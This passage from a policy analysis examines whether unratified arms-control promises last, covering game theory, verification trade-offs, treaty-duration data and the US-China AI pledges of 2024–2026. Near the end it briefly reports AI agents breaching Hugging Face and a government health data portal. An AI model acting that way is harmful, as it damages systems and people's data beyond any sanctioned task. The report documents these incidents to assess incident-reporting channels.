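A fixed end date is even worse, at least in theory. In the last year, neither side can lose the other's future restraint by cheating, so each expects the other to cheat. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments do not follow this logic all the way, and restraint under SALT II lasted almost eleven months past the treaty's expiry date.

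The threat to race permanently is also hard to believe, because both sides would be better off returning to restraint. If the injured side races for only three years and then resumes the bargain, the limit in the first example drops to 2.3 years.

Restraint can last when this condition holds, but rivals may still fail to establish it. If each expects the other to race, each does better by racing, so mutual racing is stable too. The two sides must also agree on terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on the game theorist Thomas Schelling's point that each side wants the best deal for itself as well as the gains they share. Holding out for better terms can prevent any deal. Carter and Brezhnev avoided this problem in 1980 because their negotiators had already settled the numbers.

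### When one breakout wins for good

The formula assumes that a cheater falls back to p once the other side catches it. The assumption is reasonable for missiles, because a country that discovers a few dozen extra launchers can build its own, but it fails if a breakout (a fast move beyond the agreed limit) wins the contest permanently. For example, one side might disable the other's forces, or gain a lead in AI and use it to stop anyone from catching up.

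Suppose the winner gets a permanent yearly payoff w that is larger than c. If a government that cheats can win before it is discovered, cheating beats restraint for every value of d. Patience normally supports restraint, but here it adds to the temptation to cheat, because a more patient government places more value on a permanent victory.

Restraint then depends on q, the chance that the other side catches the breakout in time to stop it. Ignoring the short period of the attempt itself, the cheater gambles between p for good and w for good, so restraint holds only if

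q ≥ (w − c) / (w − p).

Suppose a country gets a payoff of 3 from keeping its promise, 1 from cheating and being caught in time, and 11 from cheating without being caught in time. Keeping the promise is then in its interest only if the chance of timely discovery is at least 80 per cent. If the payoff from successful cheating rises to 101, that chance must be at least 98 per cent. Even certain discovery doesn't deter cheating if it comes too late for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause in which the outcome depends on whether cheating is discovered while there is still time to respond.

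Nobody knows whether AI could give one country a permanent victory. But if a government thinks it might, or suspects that its rival thinks so, the ordinary repeated game becomes a poor guide to whether they will keep a promise. A widespread belief that the first to reach some level of AI wins everything would damage an agreement more than reports of a large but temporary lead.

### The case for leaving a promise informal

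Lipson (1991) writes in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that informal deals are the most common form of international cooperation. They range from spoken understandings to detailed executive agreements. Governments choose them to avoid ratification, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or drop the terms. The stakes can be as high as in any treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal bargain, part of which they kept secret.

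Flexibility matters in the repeated game because the payoffs change. New technology may raise t until a limit that both sides were happy to keep is no longer worth keeping. Governments can adjust an informal limit before that happens, without another Senate vote.

Informality can also make inequality easier to accept. Koremenos (2014) quotes the view that informal agreements help when states cannot formally acknowledge differences in power. China, for instance, might tolerate an American lead in AI for a time but refuse to sign a treaty that acknowledged it.

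States can bargain over restraint without words, by showing through their actions what they will do if the other side holds back. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this tacit bargaining in a 1990 book on arms races. Actions are easy to misread, though, since a halt in production may be an offer or just a budget cut. Schelling's answer was that rivals who can't negotiate tend to settle on a conspicuous line, such as no use at all or a number both already know. SALT II supplied several such numbers.

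Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Reagan, wanted to use informal restraint more deliberately. In the agency's draft article *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), he proposed that each side announce its own limits as national policy, after consulting the other but without necessarily signing anything. He expected this to bring quicker results and avoid endless arguments over which weapons to include and how to verify them. He noted that Schelling and Morton Halperin had suggested something similar in 1961 and gave the SALT pledges as a current example.

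His historical examples are mixed. The United States renounced nuclear weapons in space in 1962, and a treaty banned them five years later. It renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a convention followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme despite American restraint and its own ratification of the convention, and outsiders could not confirm this until scientists began to defect in 1989.

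Adelman also had a political reason to praise restraint without treaties, because critics were attacking Reagan as the first president in twenty years not to conclude an arms accord. The New York Review of Books wrote that his article and another by the negotiator Paul Nitze resembled a coordinated campaign before talks with Moscow in January 1985. Adelman listed among the advantages of parallel policies that they were easy to modify. Nineteen months after he drafted the article, Reagan dropped the SALT pledge by issuing a statement.

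### What a formal commitment might add

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes legal form as a matter of degree. The hardest law is precise, binds states, and gives a third party authority over how they apply it. Law becomes softer as any of these features weakens, and governments often prefer the softer forms.

By this measure, ratification would have hardened SALT II only a little. The text was already precise. No third party could rule on disputes, but that was also true of the ratified ABM Treaty. Ratification would have added a full legal obligation and put the deadlines for dismantling weapons into effect.

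The legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its substance (how much it requires states to change) and from its arrangements for checking and penalties. Governments can trade one of these for another. If one side insists on a binding text, the other may accept only limits that require little change from it. A treaty with a perfect compliance record may therefore have required almost nothing, so it is hard to attribute the compliance to ratification.

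Reputation is the most obvious thing a treaty could add. Lipson argues that states make their promises more credible by staking their reputation on a treaty. In the repeated game, this lowers a violator's payoff after discovery. Suppose a state that breaks a ratified treaty loses an extra point a year, perhaps because other states stop trusting it on trade or defence. In the example with t = 11, that payoff then falls from 1 to 0, and the tolerable lag rises from 2.1 to 3.0 years. This is a worthwhile improvement, though better monitoring might help as much by shortening the actual lag. Reputation also does nothing to deter a violation that nobody finds, as the Soviet biological programme showed.

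*The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) treats ratification as a signal to other governments that a president sincerely intends to keep an agreement. Winning two thirds of the Senate takes time and political effort, and a president who expects to break the agreement has less reason to make that effort. Martin predicts that presidents will use treaties for the agreements that promise the largest benefits.

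Seeking Senate ratification signals sincerity only if it takes an effort that a sincere president would make and an insincere one would not. Arms control fits this condition poorly. A government that plans to cheat gains a great deal if its rival trusts it, so it might make the effort too. And if the Senate is so hostile that even sincere presidents avoid it, a rival can't infer anything about the president's intentions from the lack of a treaty. A rival also learns little about the next president from the current one's signal. In China, ratification takes the leadership so little effort that it would be a weak signal.

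Treaties may not even be harder to leave than other international agreements. *Samsons or Methuselahs* contrasts Martin's view with the opposite claim, that a president can abandon a treaty more easily than an agreement approved by both houses of Congress. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) explains that a treaty's direct effect in American law ends if the president withdraws from it, but a statute that Congress passed to approve an agreement does not end in the same way. A statute might therefore do more than a Senate vote to make an AI promise last.

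### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Rivals could detect cheating sooner by letting in each other's inspectors, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors who can confirm compliance also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the reluctance, because a state that wanted a deal could prove its compliance by opening up.

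In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other monitors it and offers concessions in return for restraint. The result also holds when both can arm. With some of their letters changed, a promise not to arm is credible if

d[q + m(1 − q)]S ≥ dqG − k.

Here q is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, and m is the chance that monitoring exposes work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the weapon would be worth compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left-hand side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right-hand side is its expected gain. Monitoring has to be better when the weapon is quicker to build or more valuable. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

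Monitoring must also leave the monitored state secure. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do by attacking or building up its own forces, and at some point it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal. Inspection works only if some level of access is high enough to expose cheating and low enough to be safe, and sometimes no such level exists. States can avoid this problem if their own satellites and spies are good enough to support what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

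Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Checking land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how little war material it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

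In the more disturbing case of Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at his palaces and at the security office that both concealed the programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving he had disarmed and protecting himself. This is a strong claim, since American leaders also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons.

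The Cold War cases offer a closer comparison because the same two rivals failed and then succeeded. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites improved. A ban on intermediate-range missiles was harder to check because their mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round of talks, the negotiators limited the most intrusive inspections to one production site and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. That led to the INF Treaty of 1987.

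The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the racing the trade-off explains. The evidence also depends on what officials said about the danger of inspections, and officials who dislike a deal can exaggerate that danger. Soviet leaders, for example, eventually decided that their own generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. The trade-off also explains how agreements begin better than how they end. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties after political changes at home, even though monitoring was good enough.

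The trade-off looks severe for AI in one respect, because an inspector who examined a frontier developer closely enough to confirm that it was within a limit might also learn its training methods or find a way to steal its model's weights. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian companies in a country with a free press than at military sites in a secretive one, so China would probably find them more threatening than the United States would.

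Three proposed ways to ease the problem are to replace inspectors with better sensors, to make societies more open so that they are easier to watch from outside, and to have a neutral body report only whether a state is complying. The third works only if both sides trust the neutral body, and Saddam Hussein had good reason to distrust it.

A wider limit can also reduce the need for intrusive checks. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell civilian trucks from military ones. The general difficulty, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception*, is that governments want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. A cap on all large training runs would be easier to check than a cap on military ones alone, but it would cost the civilian economy more.

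### What the theories predict, and where they conflict

An unratified limit should last longest if cheating gains little, if each side can detect it from outside, and if the injured side can respond before the cheater has won. SALT II met these conditions fairly well, since a few dozen extra launchers could not win a war and each side could count the other's silos by satellite. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no agreed checks, but neither side was much tempted to keep the weapons, and low temptation can make up for slow detection. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to sustain than either of these if one of the governments believed that a secret lead could become permanent.

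The theories conflict on legal form. Martin's argument favours a treaty when the benefits are large, while Lipson's favours informality when conditions change quickly. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have both features. The two governments could make the lasting parts formal, such as a joint commission and a duty to notify, and set the numerical limit in political statements that they can revise. But they would be most tempted to cheat on the limit, so that is where a treaty's stronger commitment would be most useful.

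The two explanations also differ on the effect of political upheaval. In the repeated game, a likely change of leader weakens restraint because it shortens the future a government can count on. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Both can be true, because a new leader may open talks that a predecessor refused but may also abandon a predecessor's agreement.

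The sharpest disagreement is over whether ratification adds much once monitoring is good. If the repeated-game model captures the main reasons states comply, a well-monitored pledge should hold better than a poorly monitored treaty. The obvious comparison is between the Iran nuclear deal, a well-monitored pledge, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a poorly monitored treaty, but it doesn't settle the question. Iran kept its pledge under inspection until after a new American president had withdrawn from the deal. The Soviet Union violated the convention for years while remaining a party to it.

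## What data on many agreements and public opinion show about legal form

Neither theory nor a handful of famous cases can settle whether ratification makes a promise last longer. Larger samples help only a little. Researchers have counted thousands of American agreements, but very few limit weapons, and the study closest to the question compares two kinds of agreement that are both legally binding.

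### How common non-binding agreements are

Until recently nobody, including the US government, had a central list of American non-binding agreements. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built two databases covering about three decades. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department, and the other more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. Only eleven of the 82 agencies and offices they examined had published substantial collections online, so they filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments.

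The yearly number of formal non-binding agreements rose over the period, and rose faster from the late 2000s, while binding agreements became rarer. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year and Barack Obama 148. Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Obama about five. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) describes the longer decline in treaties as a path to obsolescence.

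Some of the rise in non-binding agreements may reflect better record-keeping, because agencies are less likely to have digitised their older documents. But nearly all the officials Bradley and colleagues interviewed said their agencies were using such agreements more, and experts in other countries mostly reported the same. The gaps in military records are more serious for a study of arms control, because the Defense Department identified 6,000 potentially relevant documents but had released only several hundred when the study ended.

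Most of the formal agreements concern routine cooperation. About 57 per cent contain commitments on regulatory cooperation and 53 per cent on exchanging information, while defence is the main subject of 14 per cent and nuclear or other non-proliferation of 9 per cent. In one agreement, for example, American and Canadian agencies committed to work together against alcohol and tobacco smuggling. If one side loses interest in such an arrangement, the other can stop too and has lost little. A country that held back on AI for a year while its rival continued would find it harder to make up the lost time.

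The interviews explain better than the totals when officials want a binding text. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preferred binding agreements on sharing information because they put "greater emphasis on the commitment". Antitrust officials at the Justice Department tend to use non-binding memoranda with China, India and Russia, and see them as a way to build trust before signing anything binding. This is some support for starting with a non-binding AI agreement with China, although antitrust officials risk much less than AI negotiators would if the other side broke its commitments.

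Governments can also disagree about whether an agreement is binding. About 45 per cent of formal non-binding agreements contain "shall", a word the State Department advises negotiators to avoid in such texts. The United States considered the 2015 Iran deal non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. None of these counts measures whether governments kept their promises, so the growing use of non-binding agreements is evidence that governments find them convenient, but not that they are reliable.

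### Whether treaties last longer

The main study of how long agreements last is Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). It covers all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported from 1982 to 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of binding agreements. Nyarko measured how long each agreement stayed on the list using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

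For each year of an agreement's age, the method estimates the hazard h, which is the number of agreements that drop off the list that year divided by the number still on it. The share that survives n years is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Small differences in the share of agreements that end each year add up over time. If 2 per cent of treaties and 4 per cent of executive agreements ended each year (invented figures), 67 per cent of the treaties would remain after twenty years but only 44 per cent of the executive agreements.

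Nyarko found that treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements, even after accounting for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. He concludes that a president who chooses a treaty signals a stronger commitment, which is roughly what Martin's theory of ratification predicts.

An agreement's departure from the list is hard to interpret. *Samsons or Methuselahs* points out that either the United States or its partner may have withdrawn, the agreement may have ended on schedule, or the parties may have replaced it with a better one. A broken agreement can also stay on the list for decades. By this measure, the Biological Weapons Convention was fully durable throughout the years when the Soviet Union was violating it. SALT II never entered into force, so its seven and a half years of observance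 would not be counted.

#### Agreements that were meant to end

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties intended the agreement to last. The United States and Taiwan, for instance, concluded four agreements on surplus American farm produce between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. A survival analysis would count this decade of steady cooperation as a series of failures.

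Koremenos has data on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which include the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed end date and to deal with matters, such as commodity prices, where the parties could not predict how the benefits would change.

Differences in intended duration could produce a gap in survival between treaties and executive agreements even if ratification had no effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 treaties and 30 of 100 executive agreements are open-ended, that the rest run for five years, and that every agreement lasts as long as its parties intended. After ten years, 80 treaties and 30 executive agreements would still be in force, although no government had broken a promise.

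Nyarko's defence is that an early end date may itself be a sign of distrust. That must be true of some agreements, but distrust is a poor explanation for early end dates in farm deals that had to follow supply and demand. However, a sample of 76 can show that intended duration matters, but not how much of Nyarko's gap it explains. Measuring that would require adding the end dates to his data and repeating the analysis.

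The objection matters in practice because an AI limit would face at least as much uncertainty as a coffee quota. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market among producing countries for a limited time. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A fixed term let both sides accept the quotas, which governments revised in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States and China might likewise accept a short-term AI limit even if neither would accept a permanent one.

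In the simple repeated game, a known end date encourages cheating because nothing follows the last year. The coffee producers, however, could expect another agreement, while the parties to SALT II had no successor ready in time.

#### Who chooses the form

Governments don't choose legal form at random, which is the main reason to distrust any simple comparison between treaties and other agreements. If senators insist on a treaty for promises they expect to matter for a long time, treaties will last longer than other agreements whether or not the Senate's vote strengthens them. Multilateral agreements add to the problem because, in Nyarko's data, they are treaties far more often than agreements with any single partner are, and a text that many countries have joined is probably harder to replace.

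The fact that SALT II was a treaty is weak evidence that Moscow valued the Senate's consent. Nyarko cites it as a case in which Moscow wanted a treaty, but according to *Samsons or Methuselahs*, the Senate compelled the change from the ordinary congressional vote used for SALT I.

In talks on the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, the George W. Bush administration first proposed parallel non-binding pledges. Vladimir Putin wanted a legally binding document, and American senators then demanded that it be a treaty. Russia seems to have cared more about legal force than about Senate approval by a two-thirds vote. If China took the same view of an AI agreement, an executive agreement might satisfy it where a political pledge would not.

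Even without these problems, Nyarko's result would not apply directly to a promise like Carter's, because his data contain no political pledges. If the less formal kind of binding agreement is shorter-lived, it is still an extrapolation to conclude that a pledge would be even shorter-lived. Most of the agreements also did not limit a rival's weapons, and a statistical control for subject can't supply the missing cases. Data on American agreements can't show how reliably China keeps political promises to a rival.

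### How ratified arms treaties ended

Critics of informal promises often stress that a president can drop them at will. Presidents have dropped ratified arms treaties too:

| Treaty | In force for the United States | Duration | Main American reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | 29 years 8 months | It blocked defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea |
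| INF Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 years 2 months | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile; China was not a party |
| Open Skies Treaty | January 2002 to November 2020 | Almost 19 years | Russia had restricted some observation flights |

George W. Bush left the first and Donald Trump the other two, and neither asked the Senate to vote on leaving. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, had some extra protection from a law requiring the president to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting the 120 days.

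All three treaties allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, which isn't unusually short. Finke cites Koremenos and Allison Nau's analysis of notice periods in 86 international agreements, where four months was at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten required at least that much. About 65 per cent of the formal non-binding texts in Bradley and colleagues' database also have a provision on termination or withdrawal.

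The strongest argument for ratification is how long these treaties lasted before anyone withdrew. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout Reagan's presidency, although he wanted missile defences. The INF Treaty also achieved more than a freeze, since the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. The unratified SALT II was observed for a much shorter time, and the reductions it required never happened.

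The three treaties differed from SALT II in more than legal form, though, because they had no end date and SALT II did. Ratified treaties with an end date, such as New START, also expire. And a list of treaties that the United States abandoned can't show how often it abandons them, since it remains in others, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The INF Treaty and the Russian promise that followed it allow a rare comparison between a ratified and an unratified limit on the same weapons. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the ranges the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first, and it dropped this promise in August 2025. The one-sided promise lasted six years, compared with 31 for the treaty. But Russia made the promise after the treaty had already failed, and the United States said from the start that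 Russia was breaking the promise by keeping the disputed missile in service. A pledge made while both governments still wanted the limit might have worked better.

The withdrawals show that ratification doesn't stop a determined president from leaving. Ratification may still make leaving less likely in a given year, and Nyarko's data support that weaker claim, though imperfectly.

### The price of Senate consent

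Some presidents must concede more than others at home to get a treaty ratified. The political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in 2018 that a president whom senators regard as a dove must offer a "ratification premium" for arms control. Sceptical senators trust a hawk's judgement that a treaty is safe, but want something extra from a dove.

Obama's experience with New START fits the argument. While seeking Senate votes in 2010, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26. Carter endorsed a large new missile, the MX, shortly before he signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never voted on that treaty.

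Such payments can partly defeat the purpose of a limit. To win 67 Senate votes for an AI treaty, a president might have to offer more money for military AI, and China would notice the increase. A political pledge doesn't require bargaining for those votes, although a president may still have to make concessions to opponents who control the budget.

The evidence for a premium is thin because the Senate has voted on so few nuclear arms treaties. It is also hard to tell a concession to senators from a policy the president favoured anyway. Presidents tend not to submit treaties that would require concessions they can't make, so the ones that reach a vote understate what is usually needed.

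### What voters punish

Voters could make a promise harder to break by punishing leaders who go back on it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost and measure it with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read versions of an event that differ in one detail, then compare how much each group approves of the leader. The random assignment prevents selection bias within the experiment.

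Stephen Chaudoin applied the method to trade in a 2014 study, telling some American respondents that a proposed trade barrier would violate an international agreement. This mainly influenced people without firm views on trade. For AI, this suggests that breaking a promise would lose a president little support among voters who had always wanted the race or always opposed it, and more among the undecided.

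Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that foreign criticism raised American support for complying with the Paris climate agreement. Its emissions targets are not legally binding, so voters evidently don't ignore promises that lack legal force. But neither this experiment nor Chaudoin's isolated the effect of legal form by comparing a treaty with an otherwise identical political pledge.

Another experiment suggests that presidents can often avoid public disapproval when they go back on their word. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that Americans were much more forgiving of a president who backed down from a threat if he said new information had changed his mind. A president leaving an AI agreement could easily claim new intelligence about Chinese cheating, and voters could not check it. However, a threat to use force is different from a promise of restraint, so the effect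 may not be the same size.

Polls on AI itself show broad support for limits. In a YouGov poll that Time reported in February 2025, 60 per cent of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In an American survey for the Future of Life Institute that October, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Campaigners for stricter rules commissioned both surveys, and the wording may have increased the support they found. Finke also considers public support plausible in the two countries, but notes that data from most other countries is sparse.

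Those answers concern limits in general, so they don't show how many people would still support a limit that depended on trusting China, or whether a Senate vote would reassure them. Researchers could test both by describing the same US-China cap to every respondent and varying only whether the Senate had approved it. They could then tell respondents that China was suspected of cheating and ask whether the president should stay in the agreement.

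## How unratified AI commitments have fared so far

Governments and AI companies have made non-binding promises about AI since 2023, so the record is still short. A promise is evidence about restraint only if it limits something its maker might otherwise do and outsiders can tell whether it is being kept. It also matters whether the promise depends on the other side's conduct, as Carter's and Brezhnev's did, and whether keeping it has ever required a sacrifice. Most AI pledges fail at least two of these criteria. The governments' pledges have faced little pressure, and the clearest test so far involved a company.

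### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, but each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting. In form, this is the closest AI diplomacy has come to the SALT II statements of 1980, though Carter and Brezhnev could refer to a detailed treaty rather than a single sentence.

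That sentence still allows an AI system to warn of an incoming attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. A leader with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation, and the promise would still be kept because a human made the decision.

Keeping the promise also seems to require no sacrifice. The United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine order a launch. The pledge resembles the moratoria on nuclear testing in this respect, but it is harder to verify. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test, while the software inside a nuclear command system is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Two years without a known breach are therefore very weak evidence of restraint, since neither government had an obvious reason to break the promise and outsiders would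 probably not have noticed a breach.

Wider declarations on military AI have lost support among the states that matter most. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over nuclear weapons, among other things. China had supported a vaguer text in The Hague the year before, but it attended the Seoul summit without endorsing the blueprint. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 states present signed principles on matters such as human responsibility and testing, and neither the United States nor China signed.

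Some governments may have declined to endorse the A Coruña principles because these were more concrete than the earlier texts. If so, support shrank as the promises became more demanding, even though none was legally binding. The declarations are not evidence of restraint between Washington and Beijing, because the two have not endorsed the same one since 2023.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

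During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China announced it separately through the State Council a day later.

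*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side, and they are almost identical. The main difference is that the American one uses "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump claimed that Xi liked the new name, but China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Officials had evidently negotiated the text line by line and then let each government use its own terms. This shows that Washington and Beijing can still produce parallel statements, at least when these commit them to very little.

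They also did it quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an incident notification system to Vice-Premier He Lifeng only the weekend before the summit, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. But the speed reflects how much they left out. Neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Almost two months later, its scope and operation were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The article describes the two sides as having agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than the agreement to establish one in the September announcements.

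A promise to report incidents also depends on governments hearing about them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that each country would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into websites or networks in either country.

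Such incidents already happen. In addition to the July attack on Hugging Face, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, Washington would have to decide whether to disclose the breach to a rival that might not have noticed it. This would test the channel, because disclosure would be embarrassing and might reveal what the model can do. No such case is publicly known.

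Earlier contacts between the two governments are not encouraging. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold AI talks, but their officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. Existing hotlines have failed too. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. At the September summit, however, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

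The new dialogue had one deadline that outsiders could check. The next exchange was due by November according to the American version, and in November according to the Chinese one. Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but the published accounts of that meeting don't mention a separate session of officials. By 28 November it was not clear whether the governments had held the exchange or were counting the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

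Neither government promised to build or use less AI, so even a dialogue that met on time would not be restraint. Trump had made this plain before the summit when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Afterwards he said that the United States was too far ahead to share its advances, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits.

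### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways in an interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

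These would be very different commitments. If an officer orders a swarm of drones into an area and the drones choose their own targets, the order is consistent with Bessent's last version because a human launched the operation. It would break the first version if each choice of target counts as a military decision. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in 2024, because it covers an officer who approves a machine's target list without reading it.

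The Chinese account does not show which version, if any, Xi accepted. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official readout, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as something the two leaders agreed. Xi had said much the same at the White House in September. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism.

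The Chinese readout doesn't mention the agreement, but that doesn't prove Bessent invented it. Official readouts are selective, and this one also left out American chip controls, although Beijing had threatened countermeasures over them two days earlier. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials did not want to publish. But only Washington has announced the promise, so the two governments have not made parallel statements, and the United States could not cite Xi's own words to hold him to it.

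No joint text on AI appears to exist. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen, but the points that The Korea Times and Croucher list from it concern nuclear war, the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither the United States nor China had explained how the military pledge would work.

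#### Guardrails without global rules

In his APEC speech on 19 November, Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he accepted that some of its harmful elements needed careful management. But a day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

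The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to international institutions but not to bargains between leaders. An unratified understanding with Xi would suit that preference, since it would need neither Senate approval nor the agreement of any third country. It would depend heavily on the two men, however. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Trump's term ends in January 2029, which gives any such understanding a known end date.

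#### Chip controls in the same week

The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips in overseas data centres three days before the leaders met. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. After the meeting, Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

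A government can measure the effect of chip controls better than the effect of a pledge, but the controls limit the rival's AI while leaving American developers free. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement was unrelated to this competition. SALT II's ceilings, by contrast, applied to the weapons in which the United States and the Soviet Union were competing.

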